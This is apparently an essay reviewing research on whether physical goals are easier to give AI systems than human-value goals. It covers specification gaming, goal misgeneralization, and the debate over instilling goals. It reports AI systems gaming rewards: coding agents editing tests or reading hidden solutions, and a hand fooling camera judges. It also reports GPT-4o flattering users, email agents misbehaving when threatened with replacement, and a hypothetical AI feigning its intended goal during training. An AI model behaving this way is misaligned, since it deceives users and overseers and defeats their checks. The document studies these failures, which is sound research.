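I think the reply works for the diamond and partly works for the dog. A test for normal reasons would probably flag the mirrored dog, because the dog would look healthy for a very unusual reason, and the test can detect that without any information about values. But it would probably flag the mirrored diamond too, even though a diamond's crystal structure is identical to its mirror image. An AI that guards a vault can still do its job if it rejects some good plans, but rejecting them is a much bigger drawback for an AI whose job is to make diamonds or strawberries in new ways.

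### Are physical goals easier to check?

Physically specified objectives are usually more robust than human-value objectives in cases that people can still inspect. If the goal concerns a stone in a vault, for example, developers can open the vault and test the stone in a laboratory, which lets them correct labels based on misleading camera footage. They can do this for thousands of training scenes, and later for a sample of the AI's real plans. A comparable test of whether someone's life has gone well is much harder to arrange.

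Some human-value questions have an advantage of their own, because the person's opinion is part of the answer. Soup is good for a diner mostly because the diner enjoys it, but whether a diamond is in a vault doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An AI that copies what people would say therefore makes a smaller mistake about the soup than about the diamond. The advantage disappears if the AI can manipulate the diner, because developers then need to know what the diner would have said without the manipulation, and they can't observe that.

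The two kinds of goal also depend on some of the same factual questions. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person could use answers to plain questions to build an objective that covers everything they value. The person would compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow, such as one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, instead of judging the distant future. They would pick the version they would rather trust with the next decision, and that version would choose a successor in turn. After many steps, the AI would act on the last version's judgement.

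Each step needs an AI that can say truthfully whether, for example, these are the same people as before or actors who resemble them. Small errors could add up. If each step has a 99.9% chance of going well, a thousand steps in a row have only a 37% chance. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk and point out that people already take it when they make choices that shape who they become. If the proposal is sound, a solution for the diamond in the vault would help human-value goals at least as much as physical ones.

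Whether a goal is physical or based on human values, developers can't check a plan if people can't recognize its effects even when they look for them. For those plans, developers have to rely on how the AI's training generalizes or on what they can find inside the model. Laboratory tests let developers check more plans when the goal is physical, but an AI that knows more physics than they do could still find a way to fool the tests.

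## What do trained systems do when the reward is a physical measurement?

Researchers have trained many systems on physical measurements such as height, speed and distance, and some earned high rewards without doing what anyone wanted. This is usually called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the outcome its designer intended. They had collected about 60 examples by then.

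### Flipping a brick instead of lifting it

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn reward. When the only reward was for a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they added smaller rewards for earlier steps:

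| Step | Measurement | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The fingertips would close inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

The grasping reward relies on the assumption that a brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. Whether this holds depends on which point on the brick is measured. While designing the rewards, Popov and colleagues tried a version that used the wrong point, and the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this version rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching it, and flipping the brick puts that face on top.

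The measurement was accurate and the arm's ontology didn't change, but the designers had left something out of the reward. This differs from cases where a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding two conditions: the top face should be above the bottom face, and the bottom face should line up with the top of the other brick. They point out that a designer can easily miss such conditions.

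Other versions of the reward failed too. One led to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. With another, the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it earned the stacking reward. But Popov and colleagues did train an arm that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. They also found that a reward for the finished stack alone was enough if practice attempts started partway through a successful stack.

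### Creatures that fell over

Simulated evolution has produced many similar cases. A program makes random variations on a design, scores each one, and bases the next generation on the best scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use this method.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for creatures that walked or slithered. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted, which kept them moving longer. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to topple before the scoring started.

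Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that could jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored each creature by how high its lowest block rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, reaching scores nearly ten times the previous ones.

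Both of Krcah's scores were defined exactly in terms of position, but they measured something other than jumping. The creatures didn't need a fault in the simulator to score well, since a real pole with a heavy top would fall in much the same way.

### Errors in the simulated physics

Sims also evolved swimmers, and some of these did depend on a fault in the simulator. It used Euler's method, which moves time forward in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but build up for fast ones. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and gained energy from the errors, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

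A simple example, which isn't from Sims's work, shows how large the effect can be. A weight on a frictionless spring should swing back and forth forever with the same energy. If it makes f swings a second and each time step lasts h seconds, Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (2πfh)²

With time steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight swinging once a second gains about 4% in energy every second, which is easy to overlook. At ten swings a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second.

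Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem when evolving soft robots in simulation. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells, and evolution soon produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells upwards, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

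These cases involve an ontology mismatch between the simulator and the real world rather than an ontology shift, because nobody replaced one world model with another. Real water and ground don't supply free energy, but the simulator contained only positions, speeds and time steps, with rules that approximated real physics. The swimmers really did move fast in the simulator, but Sims wanted a way of swimming that would make sense in real water. As with Newtonian mass, the two versions of "speed through water" agreed under ordinary conditions and differed under the conditions that earned the highest scores.

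One case closely resembles the diamond maximizer. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, perhaps something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The search scored arrangements using the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and it placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next results violated another physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. Their model was good enough for the arrangements physicists normally consider, but nothing restricted the search to those.

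Krakovna and colleagues argue that similar failures could happen outside simulators, because designers always work with a simplified picture of the world. For example, the designer of a traffic management system may never think about whether the routing software has security flaws, and a capable enough system could find and exploit one.

### Rewards from human judgement

Anyone who watched the arm flip the brick would have known that it hadn't stacked anything. People can often recognize a good result even if they can't list everything that makes it good, which is the main attraction of basing rewards on human judgement. But a system rewarded this way can also earn reward by changing what people see.

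Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Christiano and others in which people watched through a camera and judged a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The cameras in the diamond vault have the same weakness.

Language models can fool people with arguments. In an experiment that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024, people had a few minutes to judge models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing these people that the answers were correct, but it did not make the answers more accurate.

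The best-known failure of this kind happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

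Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead. The rollout finished on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. The trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it mostly measured whether users liked the answers.

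This evidence does not directly compare physical goals with human-value goals, because what a goal is about is separate from where its reward comes from. The robot hand had a physical goal but failed because its reward depended on human judgement. Conversely, a clinic that wants its patients to live well could reward a system for lowering their blood pressure, and that goal could fail because of the physical measurement.

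### Goals that are exact but not physical

Most of the recent evidence about exact rewards comes from AI agents that write software. Their reward is often a test suite, a set of automatic checks that a program must pass. These checks are precise but not physical. For example, no discovery in physics would change whether a list of numbers is in order. Results about coding agents are therefore evidence about precision, but they can't show whether it helps for a goal to be about physical things.

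Exact tests can still omit requirements. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repaired faulty programs by simulated evolution. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no items out of order.

Today's coding agents can find much more elaborate shortcuts. To measure how often they do, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (*ImpossibleBench*, 2025) changed the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed must have cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing special code for the tested cases. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of one set of short,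 self-contained problems.

The wording of the prompt also mattered a lot. On another set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. On a harder set from real projects, the stricter prompt cut cheating only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 hand a faulty task back to a person reduced cheating to 9%, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

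Results vary just as widely on other benchmarks, which give agents a legitimate way to succeed. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates of reward hacking, the common name for specification gaming by trained agents, ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. A prompt that stressed the validity of the results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. These rates depend on how attractive and accessible the shortcuts were, as well as on the agents' tendency to take them.

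### Are newer agents better?

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for cheating on existing benchmarks. They had language models judge the records of 3,810 successful attempts. An attempt counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the evaluation or misrepresented its work. The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects:

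| Model | Passed tasks in the comparison | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In many of the violations, the agent found the official solution in the project's saved history. The recent fall in violations is encouraging, but Luo and colleagues don't attribute it to better alignment, because the agents' access to that history and to the internet may have differed between models. The figures also include only tasks that the agents passed, so a task may drop out of the count because an agent stopped cheating and failed it. That explains little of the improvement in Fable 5.1, however, since Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

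Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports even lower rates during training. In a large family of coding exercises, about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes included cheating that earned a reward, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. But on the exercises that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, an automated classifier flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20–28% of each model's episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the bottom of that range. The low rate of rewarded cheating therefore seems to depend partly on how well the exercises keep attempts from succeeding.

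Exercises in which the model operates a computer through its screen were less secure. Anthropic found that around half of them either encouraged cheating or left an accessible way to cheat. Some showed a login screen without supplying a password, which rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic had checked many of these exercises using older models that weren't capable enough to find the loopholes. It has removed the affected exercises from future training until it can improve them.

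A program can also pass its tests without cheating and still not work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming projects, from a simple file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests for individual features but not a second set that combined those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test needed both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden scores tended to grow with project size. Among the worst cases, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

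Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad to me. One agent did produce a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But an agent that tries and fails to make two features work together also creates a gap, and weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect from ordinary incompetence. Either way, the program is just as broken for someone who relies on the visible tests.

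### Do precise rewards fail less often?

These cases don't show whether precise rewards fail less often than human approval. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for a collection about surprises, and OpenAI described one incident without giving a failure rate. The coding benchmarks do give rates, but for different agents with different opportunities to cheat. A fair comparison would train the same system on the same task with each kind of reward, then check the results using a measure that neither reward could influence.

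The evidence better supports the narrower claim that failures of precise rewards are easier to notice, though people can't detect them from the score alone. Krcah's somersaulting creatures scored very well, and the trick became obvious only when Krcah watched them. Failures like this were easier to notice because people could check the result in a second way and agree about what they saw. For example, nobody would argue that an upside-down brick on the table is stacked. For software, a hidden set of tests can provide the second check.

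OpenAI's testers looked at GPT-4o's answers before the release, but some could report only a feeling that something was off. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week and that no single default could suit all their preferences. An answer that one user finds supportive may seem like flattery to another, which makes it harder to say exactly when the model has gone wrong or been fixed.

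Precise rewards also seem easier to repair, although one repair is often not enough. Krcah's second score had a loophole, like the first, and Punch's physicists stopped after two failures. Luo and colleagues describe a coding task in which agents could read the solution in the project's history. The first repair blocked that route but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. The task looked secure because the original cheat no longer worked, but one of seven new attempts found the copy. After they removed the copy, none of the new attempts reached the hidden material, and one agent solved the task without cheating.

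Developers can also repair rewards based on approval. They can collect more feedback on the cases that fooled the judges. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o and began adding sycophancy checks to its release process. But more ratings from the same users might not help if those users like being flattered. For a physical goal, developers can usually replace a misleading measurement with a better one without settling what people ought to want.

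Apart from the errors in simulated physics, all these failures came from bad specifications, and none involved an ontology shift. They show that a precise goal can still be incomplete, but they provide no evidence about whether a physical goal would survive a change in the agent's world model. The repairs also relied on a fixed ontology. Popov and colleagues could measure from a different point on the brick because the simulator gave the brick's exact position. With a learned world model that had just changed, they would first have to identify which part of the model represented the brick.

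## Can a system trained on the right physical goal learn a different one?

The arm that flipped a Lego brick earned its reward, and its designers could stop the flipping by correcting what the reward measured. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct, because the system may learn a different goal that coincides with the intended one during training.

The score in the new situation helps distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system that games its specification scores well on the reward, while one that has misgeneralized scores badly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trace the difference to the feedback, which is wrong in specification gaming but correct in goal misgeneralization, where it fits more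 than one goal. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new situation. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of ability.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game with procedurally generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

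The success rate can overstate how well an agent has learned to pursue the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained on 100,000 levels of this kind got the coin in 59% of the test levels. But a baseline agent that ignored the coin ran into it by accident in 55.5% of them, and the trained agent may have done better only because it survived longer.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this behaviour. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels where it could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and it went through and kept going right every time. Its critic, the component that estimates how much reward to expect from each position, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and a coin in view made no noticeable difference. So the critic had learned to predict reward from the wall instead of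 the coin, while the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned to go right.

The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and rarer still with larger shares. The 2% gives an agent surprisingly little incentive to seek the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of those levels, it loses only about 0.9% of its reward (0.02 × 0.45).

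Other agents, trained in a maze game, needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The description "yellow diagonal line" is exact, but the training did not reward following the shape over following the colour.

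### A wrong goal that isn't about an object

Shah and colleagues found the same kind of failure in Gopher, a language model. They gave it ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of the unknowns in a sum and then answers. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled one or three unknowns correctly. But when the sum was 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to answer once it had all the values. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question first".

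In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that hit them. They trained the agent in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, and tested it in 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which were long enough for it to experience a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

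Here the agent's own success created the unfamiliar situation. An agent that maximizes diamond could do this on a much larger scale, because it would keep changing the world long after the world had stopped resembling its training conditions.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples don't show how common it is. Friedl and colleagues have since proved more generally that when training is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, many training methods may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other situations.

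### Which goal does an agent learn when several fit?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained most of the agents again on a second object, then gave the agents a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs. Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose, but the choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

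Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. Which feature an agent learns to pursue therefore seems to depend on details of the training and the objects, and a designer can't predict it from the definition of the goal.

Earlier goals also persisted. Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, which training raises until the goal object is worth enough. Suppose, to simplify, that all features count equally and that the target value is 1. Training on red diamonds makes red worth 0.5 and diamonds worth 0.5. If the agent then trains on red crosses, red already supplies half of the target, so training adds only 0.25 to each of the new goal's features:

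| | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red diamonds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After further training on red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

The agent would now go to a red cross if that were the only object, as the second stage of training requires, but it would prefer a red diamond. Brown and Young's fitted model gives features different weights, so the effect could be weaker than this. Their experiments used one type of network and only one training run for each sequence of goals.

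### Training on levels that expose the difference

Developers could vary the training levels more, but they may not think to vary the feature that matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to find levels that reveal a wrong goal without knowing that goal in advance. The method uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score.

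Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and only a share α of the training levels separates the intended goal from the wrong one. An agent with the wrong goal can then lose at most α on average. If training stops when the agent is within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, the agent can finish training with the wrong goal. To prevent this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a second program to pick levels where the agent had high regret, meaning its score was far below the best possible score on that level. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the program gives it more levels with the cheese somewhere else. They proved that an agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret also scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels, however rare the levels that separate the two goals were in the original mixture.

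In experiments with three maze tasks, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels in two tasks, and about 1% in the third, distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. The strongest regret method worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. However, it calculated the best possible score exactly, which developers usually can't do. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training on one task, in which the agent had to collect keys and open chests.

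The method assumes that developers can train the agent on the revealing levels and that the reward is reliable there. Both assumptions are easy to meet in a maze.

### Robots that reach for where the object used to be

The coin problem also occurs in much newer systems. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five of the models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

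π0.5 failed even though it seems to have located the object. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the part of the model that processes the bottle's name shifted its attention to the new position. They then blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction can affect the arm. On a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route that passes through the image cut this to 0, while blocking the route that bypasses the image raised it to 64. Blocking the bypass had little effect in the original scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts.

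So the model had largely identified what the word "bottle" referred to, but its actions still often depended on something else. In the terms used for giving a system a goal, binding had mostly worked but training had not. When objects stay in their usual places, the model makes the same movement whether it locates an object by sight or relies on its remembered position, so successful training does little to favor sight.

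In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) dealt with this by generating more varied data. They started with 50 human demonstrations for each of 130 tasks. They used a simulator to move and rotate the objects and adapt the arm's movements, then kept only the attempts that passed the task's automatic success check. This produced 132,610 training examples, about 20 for every human one. On tests that moved objects or changed the task, their system averaged 0.55, while the earlier models on the benchmark's leaderboard averaged at most 0.11.

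That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain, because π0.5 does better on the changed tasks when it gets the same instructions as the new system. The new system also receives a list of object positions, so the data can't explain all of the gain. It does act on those positions, since success on one set of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5% when Singh and Kanjilal shuffled them and left the camera images alone. They had not varied the objects' colours or textures, and their weakest result was on a test that changed how objects looked.

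### Language models and ambiguous values

Human values can be just as ambiguous in training data. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a small language model was trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a concern for affordability. Another copy was trained on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Both copies then learned the cheese preferences themselves. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

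Li and colleagues used the same method to teach models why they shouldn't harm people to protect themselves. They tested the models as company email agents that find out they may be replaced. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Explanations can therefore partly replace examples that separate the goals. It is uncertain how far this extends, because one of the models did about as well without the documents after enough ordinary training that included written reasoning.

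Checking only the final answers can also miss what a model is learning. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes prompting a model to cheat on programming tests, keeping only the answers that didn't cheat, and training on those answers with the prompt removed. GPT-4o-mini then cheated more often, apparently because about half of the retained answers came with reasoning about the tests. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the same training reduced cheating in models that already cheated a lot.

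Language-model agents can also abandon a written goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told agents in a simulated investment fund either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, then sent them emails and news favouring the other goal. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of its budget each agent invested in line with its goal than it did without this pressure. When the goal was stated plainly, the four models' drift scores were 0.51–0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25–0.37 for the emissions goal. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift significantly. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly resist such pressure but often continue the drift if they take over from a weaker agent that has already drifted.

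I wouldn't take the lower scores as evidence for physical goals, even though emissions are a physical quantity and profit isn't. The comparison covers only one pair of goals, and the models may have been more inclined to prioritize the climate than a fund's profits. This failure also differs from goal misgeneralization, because the agents were given the right goal and other messages drew them away from it.

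### Is it cheaper to separate physical goals?

A coin in a video game is about as definite as a target can be, since the program stores its exact position. Agents trained to reach the coin still learned to go to the right-hand end of the level instead, which was an equally definite target. Training on cases where the two goals earned different rewards helped.

Such cases are often easy to create for physical goals. Moving a coin takes a small change to the program, and the program still registers when the agent touches the coin. Random placement can also rule out wrong goals that nobody has thought of. If some feature coincides with the target in half of all randomly arranged levels, the chance that it does so in 20 levels in a row is about one in a million. Developers cannot similarly rearrange people's lives so that welfare varies independently of income, smiles and what people tell an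 interviewer.

Some data about human values is also easy to produce. Li and colleagues could have separated affordability from a liking for American things by adding a preference for a cheap imported cheese over an expensive American one. Writers can also invent people who say they are happy but aren't, and the label is reliable because the writer decides the facts. But a story usually has to reveal the truth somewhere, and a model may learn to rely on that clue, which it won't have when judging real people.

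Physical goals lose some of their advantage when the reward becomes unreliable. If a fake diamond passes every test developers can afford, they will label it as real, and more such examples will teach the wrong goal. Physical goals also lose the advantage when developers can't produce cases that would reveal a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues note that many conditions stay fixed throughout training. For example, there is no world war, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. A simulator has similar gaps, because random placement varies only what its programmers included.

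What the system observes also matters. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that training may favour values that a model can express in terms of what it directly observes. For a robot that receives a list of object positions, these could well be physical goals. A language model observes text, so it may learn the goal "the user writes that they are pleased" more easily than a goal about a strawberry on a plate or the user's welfare.

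### How is a moved coin like an ontology shift?

Moving the coin separates two goals that had always coincided, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, much as relativity separated two meanings of "mass". In both cases, the earlier evidence fits either reading. Similarly, when an agent trained only on natural diamonds learns about isotopes, its training doesn't settle whether a diamond's mix of isotopes matters to its goal.

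However, the coin and the wall were both visible in the game from the start, and describing the changed level didn't require new concepts. The developers could therefore separate the two goals in advance, and they already knew they wanted the coin. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have separated two goals that differed only by isotope.

So varied training and rebinding can't replace each other. If an agent has learned to go right, even a perfect translation of its goal into its new world model will leave it trying to go right.

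Shah and colleagues suggest an approach that might help with both problems. A system would keep track of all the goals that fit its training and ask people whenever those goals would lead to different actions. In CoinRun, it would ask as soon as the coin was somewhere new. After an ontology shift, it would first have to work out how each candidate goal could apply to the new model, and the goals might then conflict so often that it could hardly act without asking.

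## Does it help that language models already understand both kinds of goal?

People who ask a current AI model how to buy a diamond, or how to split a bill fairly, don't have to define "diamond" or "fairly", because the model has learned both words from human text. Without a language model, a programmer building a diamond maximizer needed a function that could find carbon in a world model, and one who wanted human flourishing would have needed something much longer. With a language model, a programmer can state either goal in a sentence, so the physical goal has lost much of the advantage it had from being easier to state.

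Human text also contains information that can help a model avoid some misreadings of the diamond goal. Chemistry textbooks describe neopentane as a gas, so a model that has learned from them can infer that someone who wants diamond doesn't want neopentane. Text also records past rebindings, such as how chemists kept using "carbon" after they discovered isotopes. It records changes in the use of "person" too, though with more disagreement.

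### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. Barnett focused on value identification, or producing an explicit function that can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. MIRI's researchers had often described this as hard because human values are complex. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

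GPT-4, the leading model when Barnett wrote, usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett thought it important that anyone could read these answers, because an AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. Developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as the value function that earlier writers had expected to be so hard to specify.

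Such a function would be only about as reliable as a person. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump required nothing more reliable, since the judgements missing from the wish were all in the user's own brain. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

The claim about behaviour has held up fairly well for ordinary requests, but less well for agents that act on a computer. On the benchmark of harmless requests that earlier agents had handled badly, newer coding agents still often caused the same harm. If asked beforehand, the agent that emptied a user's file would presumably have said that the user would mind.

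### Knowing what diamond is and wanting to make it

Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty was getting a goal into an AI's preferences, and that predicting human judgements had never seemed the hard part. In this view, the complexity of human values mattered because it made the goal harder to instil. Yudkowsky compared a better understanding of values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build one, but they don't solve the main problem.

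Bensinger explained why beliefs and preferences might differ in this way. Training can correct an AI's false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to bad predictions, but having the wrong goal need not make an AI's predictions any worse.

Bensinger's example used a physical goal, maximizing diamond. Suppose developers try to train an AI to do this, but it ends up with the goal of calculating digits of pi. If it works out that making diamond now will help it calculate more digits later, it will make diamond throughout training, and its results will look perfect. Or suppose training only partly succeeds and the AI comes to value carbon atoms in general. Although an AI that has learned half of physics has a reason to learn the rest, an AI that values carbon has no reason to start caring how the atoms are bonded.

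So if the reply is right, it applies to goals about diamond as much as to goals about human welfare. We can't predict what a model will pursue from its understanding of "diamond" any better than from its understanding of "fairness". The robot arm that located a wine bottle and then reached for the bottle's old position is a small example of this gap between what a system understands and what it does.

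A commenter objected that developers choose what training corrects. If half the training examples concern right and wrong, training penalizes a bad preference as much as a false belief. A model that has learned never to lie, for instance, would lose reward for telling the truth to Nazis, and would learn to make an exception. This is a good answer for preferences that show up in behaviour the developers can judge. It doesn't cover the AI that wants digits of pi, which could learn the exception as a fact about what its developers reward.

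Another commenter pointed out that a better world model makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the bits needed to pick out each goal in a given world model:

| Goal | Weak world model | Strong world model |
|---|---|---|
| Make diamond | 300 | 12 |
| Improve human welfare | 30,000 | 20 |
| Do whatever the raters will approve | 2,000 | 10 |

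The gap between diamond and welfare shrinks from 29,700 bits with the weak model to 8 with the strong one, which supports Barnett. But if all three goals fit the training equally well, and each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, then with the strong model, seeking approval is 4 times as likely as making diamond and 1,024 times as likely as improving welfare. With the weak model, making diamond would have been the most likely of the three.

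Barnett agreed that the argument could be summarized as the claim that a very short program can now point to roughly human values by calling GPT and asking it what is good. A critic answered that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody would count this as progress on alignment. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI and give it access to the AI's whole train of thought.

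That would be a big improvement on the phone call. But a capable agent that searches for plans the built-in judge will approve may find plans it approves by mistake, much as some models have learned to flatter human raters. The judge could make such mistakes about diamonds too, though people could then test the stone.

### Do trained networks arrive at the same concepts?

An AI would be easier to instruct if its concepts tended to match ours regardless of how it was trained. The natural latents theorem gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's, and researchers have looked for this kind of agreement in real networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

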